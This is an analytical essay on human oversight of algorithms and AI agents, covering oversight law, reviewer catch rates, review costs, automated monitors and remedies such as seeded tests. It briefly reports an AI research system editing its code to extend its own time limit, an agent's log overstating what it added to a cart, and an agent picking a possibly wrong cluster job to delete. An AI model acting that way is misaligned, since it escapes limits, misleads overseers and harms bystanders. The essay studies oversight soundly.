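In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should have fixed or rejected. Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

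Technical language can also make a contested policy look neutral. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that the Polish government obscured a change in unemployed people's rights by presenting profiling as scientific progress. Having a clerk present may also have helped obscure the change, because officials could describe the computer's result as advice.

Neither argument is a reason for organisations to stop naming someone who is responsible. Doctors who put their names on a denial risk their reputations, which may deter some of them from signing one they know is wrong. An employer that wants to do something illegal also needs the cooperation of everyone who has to sign, and any of them can refuse or tell someone. Much of what the public knows about PxDx came from former Cigna doctors and executives who talked to reporters, and a fully automated system would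 have had fewer such witnesses.

A named reviewer also gives people someone to appeal to, although this may not be enough. Van Terheyden knew which doctor had signed his denial, but he got his money only after the case reached a doctor who didn't work for Cigna.

Deterrence works only if the reviewer can refuse. A reviewer with 1.2 seconds per claim and a monthly scorecard can be punished for a bad decision without having had a fair chance to decide well. The argument for holding reviewers accountable therefore also applies to the managers who set their pace.

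### What the law requires of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The law explicitly mentions automation bias, and developers must enable overseers to remain aware of it, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

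Under the Act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since people who know about the bias can still fall for it. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or bans targets that discourage refusals, though a regulator could argue that oversight under such targets isn't effective. Ordinary coding agents generally fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 doesn't cover most permission prompts.

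Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example when the person explicitly consents, but even then they can usually contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

The word "solely" in "solely automated" gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process. To prevent token involvement from counting, EU data protection authorities require in their guidelines that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a computer's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated. Signing 50 decisions in ten seconds would almost certainly fail this test. The test would be harder to apply to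 a clerk who reads each file for five minutes and almost always agrees with the computer.

In the United States, the rules vary by state and industry. The table gives examples from *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026), which reviews laws and bills up to August 2026.

| State | Status | Decisions covered | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia | Law, 2025 | Critical decisions in criminal justice | Some "human involvement" |
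| Washington | Law, 2026 | Denials of health benefits | A physician must review a denial by an algorithm |
| California | Bill, 2026 | Hiring, firing and promotion | The reviewer must gather independent evidence |
| Texas | Law, 2025 | Denials of health benefits | No use of algorithms to deny benefits |

The California bill sets the most demanding standard for a human reviewer. An employer could not comply by having a manager agree with a score, because the manager would need evidence besides the score. A rule that only requires "review" leaves more room for argument. Cigna, for example, maintains that its doctors did review the claims.

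Some proposals give employers a reason to conduct a cursory review. Khan describes bills that exempt a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the result. She warns that this exemption can become an "escape clause".

Few of the proposals deal directly with the employer's incentives. One California bill would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version would also have banned performance measures that might pressure workers to accept the model's recommendations. That ban would have addressed the problem Day described, since the authority to refuse does little for workers who may lose their jobs for using it. Another California bill would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. That would address Elish's concern about blame, but it could weaken deterrence unless the employer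 remains liable.

### Can human overseers prevent discrimination?

One of the main hopes behind these rules is that human overseers will stop an AI from discriminating. European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and asked each to make 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan.

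The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well. One group decided alone. A second group got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

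The warning did not make professionals using the generic AI noticeably more cautious, since they followed it about as readily as the other group followed the fair AI. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those using the fair AI did not, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women and against Italians.

These professionals often overrode the AI, so they were not rubber-stamping its advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would have earned more by always following the advice. Many overrides served their own preferences, such as Germans favouring German applicants and Italians favouring Italians. The rate of overrides alone therefore can't prove that oversight is working or that it has failed.

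EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". The experiment supports that conclusion but doesn't show that oversight was useless, because the researchers compared people who had AI advice with people who had none, and did not report how much discrimination the AI would have caused by itself. The professionals ignored so much of the generic AI's advice that they probably discriminated against women less than someone who always followed it would have.

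The experiment also paid people for picking good performers but not for being fair, as real employers often do. In follow-up interviews, the professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Only 13 people, all volunteers, took part in this stage, but their answers suggest that training reviewers to notice discrimination may achieve little if their employer doesn't want them to act on it.

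### Does any rule require a measured catch rate?

None of these European or American rules requires an organisation to measure what share of harmful or mistaken decisions its reviewers stop. They specify who must be involved, what that person must be able to do and sometimes what evidence they must consider. US federal standards don't even set a maximum delay for the remote assistants who advise robotaxis.

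An organisation can therefore have trained reviewers with full authority to refuse and still not know whether they catch half of the mistakes or almost none. Regulators could ask what share of mistakes reviewers catch when deciding whether oversight is effective or meaningful, but the rules don't require an organisation to know. Green's proposal comes closer to requiring this, because an agency would need evidence that its oversight works before using the algorithm.

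Employers could also easily raise a required catch rate without improving their reviews. A company that writes its own test cases can make them easy, and reviewers who recognise a test may slow down for it and rush through everything else. The figure would be more credible if someone independent chose the test cases and the employer had to report how long reviewers spent on ordinary cases.

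## What does a caught error cost?

Almost every action a reviewer reads is harmless, so review that costs a cent per action can cost a lot per error caught. Whether it is worth buying depends on how much harm those errors would have done. One formula combines these quantities:

expected cost per action = *r* + *b*(1 − *c*)*H*

Here *r* is the cost of one review, *b* is the base rate, *c* is the catch rate and *H* is the average harm when a dangerous action goes through. The company pays *r* on every action but suffers *H* only when its reviewer misses a dangerous one.

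Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. A cheap reviewer spends 20 seconds on each action at $2 an hour, or $0.011 per action, and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones. An expert spends two minutes on each at $60 an hour, or $2.00 per action, and catches 60%.

These catch rates are illustrative. The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's paid testers, and nobody has measured the rate for workers paid $2 an hour. The 60% is a guess, close to the share of hidden defects that advanced programmers fixed in the Python experiment, but people who fixed a defect there took almost 11 minutes on average.

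The table gives the expected cost of 1,000 actions, including the review.

| Harm from one dangerous action | No review | Cheap review | Expert review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | $50 | $54 | $2,020 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $875 | $2,400 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $8,651 | $6,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $864,011 | $402,000 |

Each error that a reviewer catches costs *r* / (*bc*), which is about $82 for the cheap reviewer and about $3,300 for the expert. Cheap review is therefore better than no review when an error would cause more than about $82 in harm. Replacing the cheap reviewer with the expert costs an extra $1.99 per action and raises the catch rate by 46.4 percentage points, so each additional error caught costs about $4,300. Expert review is the better choice when the harm exceeds that amount.

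Cheap review can return more per dollar than expert review and still be the worse choice. When a dangerous action does $1 million of harm, $11 of cheap review prevents an average of $136,000 of harm, or about $12,000 for each dollar spent. Expert review prevents only $300 for each dollar. But the cheap reviewer lets 86% of the dangerous actions through, and the company would be $462,000 better off per 1,000 actions with the expert.

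The results also depend heavily on the base rate. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, both thresholds rise tenfold, to about $820 and $43,000. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the real numbers from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. In its illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. An automated reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. The seven refusals don't give a measured base rate, because some of those actions may have been harmless and the reviewer may have allowed dangerous ones.

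The snapshot does show how much a sandbox could save. If seven of the 10,000 actions were dangerous and all seven were among the 720, about one in 100 of those 720 would be dangerous. An expert who reviewed only the 720 would catch errors at a cost of about $340 each, a tenth of the earlier figure.

### What the reviewer's wage leaves out

OpenAI paid $12.50 an hour for annotators in Kenya who earned about $2 an hour. At the client's rate of $12.50, a 20-second review costs about seven cents and is worth doing only when the harm exceeds about $510.

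Waiting for a review can cost far more than the reviewer's wage. If a programmer earning $60 an hour has nothing else to do while a remote reviewer spends 20 seconds on a command, the delay costs 33 cents, thirty times what the reviewer earns in that time. If we count this delay as well as the reviewer's $2 hourly wage, cheap review is worth having only if the harm exceeds about $2,500. A programmer who can leave the agent running and do other work loses much less.

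False alarms also add (1 − *b*)*fk* to the cost of each action, where *f* is the false alarm rate and *k* is the cost of a needless refusal. If a cheap reviewer refused 3% of harmless actions, about as often as Claude Code users refuse prompts, and each refusal wasted a minute of the programmer's time, false alarms would cost three cents per action, almost three times the reviewer's wage per action. The threshold for cheap review would rise from $82 to about $300.

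### Can sixteen cheap reviewers replace an expert?

If one cheap reviewer misses most dangerous actions, a company could show each action to several and stop it when any of them objects. If each reviewer catches a share *c* of the dangerous actions and their errors are independent, *n* reviewers catch 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ. Seven cheap reviewers would catch 64%, slightly more than the expert, for eight cents per action reviewed. Sixteen would catch about 90% for 18 cents.

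Now suppose that half of the dangerous actions look harmless to every cheap reviewer, and that each reviewer catches 27.2% of the other half. Each one still catches 13.6% overall, so a test of individual reviewers would give the same result as before, even though the group would catch far fewer of the dangerous actions.

| Cheap reviewers | Cost per action | Caught if errors are independent | Caught if all miss the same half |
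| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.01 | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 4 | $0.04 | 44% | 36% |
| 8 | $0.09 | 69% | 46% |
| 16 | $0.18 | 90% | 49.7% |
| 32 | $0.36 | 99% | 50% |

These reviewers would not match the expert's 60%, however many were used. Going from eight to sixteen doubles the cost and adds less than four percentage points.

Whether real reviewers resemble the third column or the fourth depends on why they miss things. A distracted reviewer makes a mistake that the next one may not repeat. But if a prompt doesn't show what a command would delete, as with "make clean && make", sixteen reviewers all lack the same information. Reviewers with the same brief training are also likely to overlook the same unfamiliar commands. Anthropic did not report how often different testers missed the same command, so its study can't show how much their errors overlap, though the testers and auto mode seemed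 to miss some of the same things.

Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If sixteen reviewers each independently refuse 3% of harmless actions, together they will stop 39%. Requiring two objections to stop an action would reduce that to 8%, but the catch rate would fall from 90% to 66%, even if the reviewers' errors were independent. People who know that fifteen others will see the same action may also read it less carefully.

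### What people and models charge

The best direct comparison of prices for human and AI review comes from advertising. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested professional reviewers and six AI models on 1,500 social media videos. The task was brand safety, or finding videos that advertisers don't want their adverts beside. Reviewers looked for drugs, alcohol and tobacco in one set of 500 videos, death, injury and war in another, and children's content in a third. They watched up to 60 seconds of each video. The researchers calculated the cost of human review from the time spent and the hourly wage.

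| Reviewer | Cost for 1,500 videos | Risky videos caught | Share of flagged videos that were risky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | $974 | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $56 | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $28 | 95% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | $419 | 83% | 94% |

People scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the last two columns, and the best models scored 0.91. The Gemini models caught about as many risky videos as people did, at 3% to 6% of the price, but they raised more false alarms. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 154 of the 677 safe videos, compared with 16 for people. In one case, all six models mistook a Japanese video about caffeine addiction for one about drugs.

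More than half of the test videos were risky, so the test understates how much false alarms would matter in ordinary use. Suppose only one video in 1,000 is risky, and people re-check everything that Gemini 2.0 Flash flags. At the same error rates, reviewing 1,000 videos would cost about $185, compared with $649 for people alone. Roughly four fifths of the $185 would pay for people to dismiss false alarms.

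The comparison probably favors the people over the models. A senior colleague measured the people's accuracy by checking a sample of their work, and the researchers scored the models against labels from the same team. The models are also much less capable than current ones. On the other hand, the researchers work for Zefr, which sells brand-safety technology.

Checking an agent's action with a small model costs even less. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, that model costs ten cents for every million tokens it reads and 50 cents for every million it writes, as long as the prompt is no longer than 100,000 tokens. A check that reads 20,000 tokens of an agent's session and writes 200 costs about $0.002, a fifth of the cheap reviewer's price. A person would need about an hour to read that much text and could read about 80 words of it in 20 seconds.

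Claude Code normally uses a larger model than Haiku for its checks. Even if each check cost ten times as much, a caught error would cost about $24 at an 89% catch rate, compared with $82 for the cheap reviewer. At the 30% catch rate that Ji and colleagues found on ambiguous actions, it would cost $70. Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for these checks in August 2026. It may still charge companies on Enterprise plans, since separate requests to the checking model count towards their usage.

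Claude Code also saves money by checking actions in two stages. As Anthropic described the system in March, a quick yes-or-no check screens each action, and the model reasons at length only about the actions this check flags. The quick check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. If the longer reasoning cost ten times as much as the quick check, the two stages together would cost less than twice as much as the quick check alone.

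The second stage lowered the false alarm rate to 0.4%, but it raised the miss rate for dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real actions in Anthropic's test set. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and each false alarm costs $1, adding the second stage is worthwhile only if a missed dangerous action does less than about $780 of harm on average. If a false alarm costs five cents, because the agent finds another way to do the task, the limit is about $40. A company whose agents can reach a live database might therefore prefer the stricter first stage and accept more interruptions, although 52 actions are too few to settle the question.

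Thorough automated review isn't especially cheap. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a service that uses a team of agents to look for bugs in each pull request. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, roughly the same as 20 minutes of work by a programmer earning $60 an hour. Anthropic reports that the share of its own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. It doesn't report how many bugs the agents missed.

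AI is also not always cheaper than offshore labour. The research firm Gartner forecasts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer-service problem it resolves, more than many offshore workers cost today, according to HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. But resolving a customer's problem can take a long conversation, whereas checking a command usually takes one short answer.

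### When expert attention runs out

The $60 wage understates what an expert's review costs if there aren't enough experts. An expert who reviewed for six hours a day, at two minutes per action, would get through 180 actions. Under the earlier assumptions, they would catch a dangerous action about every nine days, and their own work would stop while they reviewed.

Automated reviewers also use up experts' time, because someone has to decide whether each finding is right. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, include this cost in their rule for OpenAI's code reviewer. They want it to report findings for which the following value is as high as possible:

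*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(human verification) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm)

Comments from OpenAI's reviewer on pull requests written entirely by Codex led to code changes 46% of the time. If 46% of comments are correct, checking each one takes five minutes at $60 an hour, and a false alarm costs another $2, then a comment is worth reading only if a correct one saves more than about $13. OpenAI let the reviewer miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time.

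Developers seem to spend time on this checking. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. A quarter used AI to decide which changes within a pull request deserved their attention.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

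The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, although they may also have carefully read some of the pull requests they approved silently. Combining the share of pull requests left unreviewed with the growth in volume implies that roughly nine times as many received no human review.

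The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise, which is some evidence that the company could drop many human reviews without a sudden loss of quality. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or the hurried human reviews had caught little. But somebody has to notice a fault before they can revert it, and fewer people were reading the code. He et al. also point out that many defects, outages and long-term maintenance problems do not show up in reverts. A rare security hole could do more harm than hundreds of ordinary bugs and barely affect the revert rate.

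The remaining careful reviews did not get faster either. The slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish before volume grew and about 73 hours in 2026, after a peak near 114. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass human reviewers. It was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with unlimited budgets for coding tools and many new projects. There was no similar company without a target to compare it with.

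The evidence from public code repositories is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, almost the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A few prolific contributors may therefore account for much of the gap. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

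### Costs that the buyer does not pay

The $974 that human reviewers cost in the brand-safety comparison covers only their paid time. If the work makes someone ill, they and their family bear much of the cost, along with whoever pays for treatment. Suppose a job that involves disturbing material does an average of $4,000 of harm to each worker per year. Over 2,000 working hours, that adds $2 an hour, which doubles the true cost of someone paid $2 an hour. An employer that ignores this harm will buy more of the work than it would if it had to pay for the injuries, and has less reason to prevent them.

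With agents, injury to reviewers is probably a smaller problem than harm to people who had no part in the decision. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's. If the deletion had gone through, the colleague could have lost days of work, while the user who approved it might have lost nothing.

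A company that bears only part of the harm will buy too little review. If it bears a tenth, hiring the expert saves it money only when a dangerous action does more than about $43,000 of total harm. If the action does $20,000 of harm, the company bears $2,000. Choosing the cheap reviewer over the expert then saves the company about $1 per action but costs everyone else about $8.

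## Which changes make human review catch more?

Researchers have proposed many ways to help reviewers catch more, but have tested few of them on people who review AI agents. Most of the evidence comes from airport screening, medicine and simpler kinds of AI advice.

| Remedy | Evidence from people reviewing agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking about plans instead of single steps | Usage figures only | An experiment with AI-written plans |
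| Sorting actions by stakes | None | A simulation |
| Showing evidence of an action's effect | Small experiments | Tests with AI models as reviewers |
| Judging before seeing the proposal | None | Experiments on AI advice |
| Seeded tests | Used to measure reviewers, not to improve them | Airport screening, laboratory searches |
| Breaks and rotation | None | Radar, mammograms, baggage |
| Bonuses for catches | None | Online piecework |
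| Protection for people who refuse | None | Workers' accounts |

### Ask about plans instead of single steps

An agent that asks for approval of one plan instead of fifty commands tires the reviewer less, so the reviewer can give the decision more attention. Claude Code users seem to give plans more attention, since Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

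This suggests closer reading but doesn't prove it. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different library, or because reading it reminded them of something they forgot to ask for. Rejecting a plan also discards little work, since the agent hasn't changed anything yet. Plans also contain many decisions. If a plan has 16 steps and the user would object to each one 3% of the time, independently, they would reject about 39% of plans even if they read them no more closely than single requests. A better test would be to plant the same fault in plans and in single requests and compare the catch rates.

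Approving a plan can't catch a fault that appears only when the agent carries it out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of an error in the details an agent passes to a tool. "Delete the branches we no longer need" may be a good plan, but the search pattern the agent writes later may match the wrong branches.

People may also skip the plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people review an AI's plan for a writing task along with the draft it produced. Only four read the plan first, while five concentrated on the draft and three consulted the plan when they needed it.

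Another way to make decisions larger, suggested by Mitchell and colleagues, is for the agent to finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they fit. This suits edits that a programmer can undo by restoring a snapshot, but not emails or payments. It also depends on people putting some of the time they save into the larger review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners supervise agents, found that 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed changes step by step. One interviewee described almost abandoning review under delivery pressure.

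### Sort actions by what they could damage

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, publishes a typical scheme for deciding which actions need human review. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by their impact and whether someone can reverse them. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Tier | Kind of action | What the agent does | Example |
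| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | Acts without asking | Edits a local file that has a snapshot |
| Notify | Medium risk | Acts and informs the operator | Sends code to the team's private repository |
| Approve | High risk or irreversible | Waits for approval | Deletes a shared branch |

Software enforces the tiers at the point where the agent connects to its tools, so the agent can't skip a required approval by misjudging its own action. Each approval request should include the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the action's impact and a history of the agent's actions. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default.

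The scheme is supported by an argument, not measurements: reviewers do better when they see fewer needless requests. The hard part is sorting actions into tiers. A rule based on a command's name would put a harmless "make clean" in the same tier as one that deletes the source code. It would also miss harmless-looking steps that add up to a harmful result, as with the invoice file meant for the auditor. An organisation could put every doubtful action in the approve tier, but this would bring back many of the prompts it wanted to remove. The notify tier offers little protection if nobody reads the notices.

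### Show the effect, not just the agent's account

The best evidence for any remedy in agent review comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Volunteers stopped more unsafe requests when they could also see the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps, but each decision took more than twice as long.

A log helps reviewers only if it is accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched people use an agent that controls a web browser. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log showed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. The participant could have caught the mistake by checking the cart, without following the agent's steps.

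In a second study, the researchers gave 12 people three different summaries of an agent's work and asked whether its answers were right.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Average time on a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because sensible steps can still contain a wrong price or date. But each summary came with different questions, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the questions were. The list of requirements still relied on the agent's log. The researchers later built it into the redesigned display, which sped up review without noticeably raising the catch rate.

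Software can also gather evidence without relying on the agent's summary. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that links related code, commands and results, and cites the source of each. A language model uses these links to pick out decisions the user should check. In one experiment, the researchers had changed how programs behaved in ways the existing tests did not catch. For example, a scoring program might accept answers with a similar meaning when its documentation required an exact match.

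The links helped most of the eight models tested to find important decisions and the evidence for them. The gains were smaller on real work. On 100 coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores rose by one to six points out of 100. All the reviewers in these tests were models, so we don't yet know whether the links would help a person catch more.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a fly laboratory

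In Passi and Singh's fieldwork, the lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, had his own ways to check an agent's analysis of how flies walk. One was to plot the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines move together, something has already gone wrong.

A second plot showed a leg's speed, with a dotted line at the speed below which the analysis counted the foot as on the ground. A trained classifier could have used more information, but Ryo could check the dotted line by eye. He could read either plot quickly without relying on the agent's explanation. However, the plots could still look normal when every label was off by one video frame.

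An audit revealed that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group. However, Passi and Singh found that the records needed for such an audit are often scattered across plans, tool calls and messages. They propose letting users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it.

Steering means giving an agent instructions and limits before it starts. The laboratory's team disagreed about how much of the scientific method to put in the prompt. A short prompt left the agent to choose its own method, which it might get wrong. A long prompt listed the intermediate steps and supplied helper code, but took more work to write. The project's supervisor also worried that a long prompt might "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent. An ordinary user isn't testing the agent, so they can include as much of the solution as they like. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly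 worse with the short prompt, but the long prompt cost more to run.

Limits are more reliable when the agent can't change them. Passi and Singh cite an automated research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

The fieldwork involved specialists in one laboratory who were deliberately testing agents, and it didn't measure catch rates. It is most useful for showing what a good check looks like. Most agent users would need someone to design such checks for them.

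### Make reviewers judge first

Reviewers who form their own answer before seeing the machine's can compare the two. Researchers call designs that require this kind of thinking "cognitive forcing functions."

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right three times out of four, suggested what to replace. In some rounds, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table shows how often the 199 participants picked the right ingredient to replace.

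| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced to think first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think first undid just under half of the damage from wrong advice. The three ways of doing this worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

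Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72%). That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, forced thinking would reduce overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. It could still be worthwhile for actions where missing a danger is much worse than refusing something harmless.

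People rated the forced versions as more complex than the immediate suggestion (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also liked them slightly less, though that difference could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to perform worse. A company that chose its approval screen by customer satisfaction could therefore end up with one that leads reviewers to catch fewer mistakes.

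Ghosh and colleagues tried forced questions with people reviewing AI-written plans, a task closer to agent review. In their main experiment, 214 people judged plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

People who considered the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. The difference was reliable compared with people who considered a changed step, but not compared with people who were given no questions. In the paper's fuller statistical analysis, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no questions. This contradicts the simpler comparison and may be a mistake in how the results were coded. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence that such questions help.

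Opinions of the questions also varied. In the 12 interviews, one person called the assumptions questions "more annoying than helpful", and another said that imagining changes "interrupted my thought process". Ten of the 12 still preferred one of the two kinds of question to having no questions.

A permission prompt has to show the agent's proposal so that the user can approve it. But a system could ask the user which branches to delete before the agent makes its own list, then show any differences. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. Asking that before every command would probably give users another prompt to click through.

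### Plant false threats

Airports already run seeded tests during ordinary bag screening. Threat image projection systems add a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener spots the added image, the system immediately displays a message that it was a test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, many countries require such a system, and a screener whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

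Airports use the images mainly to train and monitor screeners. It is hard to measure whether they help screeners find real weapons, because nobody knows how many get through. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a benefit in laboratory searches when researchers mixed test items in with the ordinary ones. The tests may help by giving people feedback or by making targets seem less rare. But a few tests may not be enough, since the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues still missed many of the cancers added to their ordinary queue.

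Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that some test images look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or implausible combinations of weapon and bag. A screener who learned to spot the artefacts could score well without getting better at finding weapons. Similarly, a test command to wipe a database would stand out if the agent were changing the colours on a web page. Commands adapted from real incidents and matched to the agent's task would make better tests.

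A test command must never run, even if a reviewer approves it. Anthropic ensured this in its study by changing only the text the testers saw. In live work, a reviewer who approved the false text would not have approved the real command behind it, so the system would have to show the real command next. The system should also tell reviewers when they miss a test. Otherwise they will see that nothing broke and may conclude that the command was safe to approve.

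Results for individual reviewers would be imprecise. If a reviewer checks 180 actions a day and one in 100 is a test, they would see about 36 tests in a month of 20 working days. If they catch half of those, their true catch rate could be from about a third to two thirds. An employer could use such results to compare large groups or different displays, but dismissing someone over one bad month would be unfair.

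Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss tests a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people try to score well on it. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the actions become more complex. These signs take less work to collect than test results, but they can't show whether a reviewer missed anything.

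### Breaks, training, pay and protection

A better interface can't fix some of the problems with oversight work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Langer and Baum (2026) followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months, and distinguished the features of the work that interface design can support from those it can't.

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts for long-running work. Evidence from other jobs is mixed. Attention fell within half an hour in Mackworth's radar experiment, but detection held up well among experts reading mammograms. Breaks alone probably wouldn't help people reviewing agents much, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Rotation also has the drawback that each new reviewer has to find out what the agent has been doing.

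Training may help more when the reviewer doesn't understand what a command does. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, learn which errors to expect and practise noticing when their attention slips. The large gap between beginners and advanced programmers in the Python experiment is a reason for training to favour technical skill over general warnings about AI. But advanced programmers have years of practice, which a short course can't replace.

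Bonuses can improve work when extra effort makes a difference, as the proofreading experiment by Ho and colleagues found. But a bonus for each catch would also encourage reviewers to refuse everything, so an employer would have to charge for false alarms. If a catch earns *R* and a false alarm costs *P*, a reviewer who wants to earn as much as possible should refuse an action when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds:

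*P* / (*R* + *P*)

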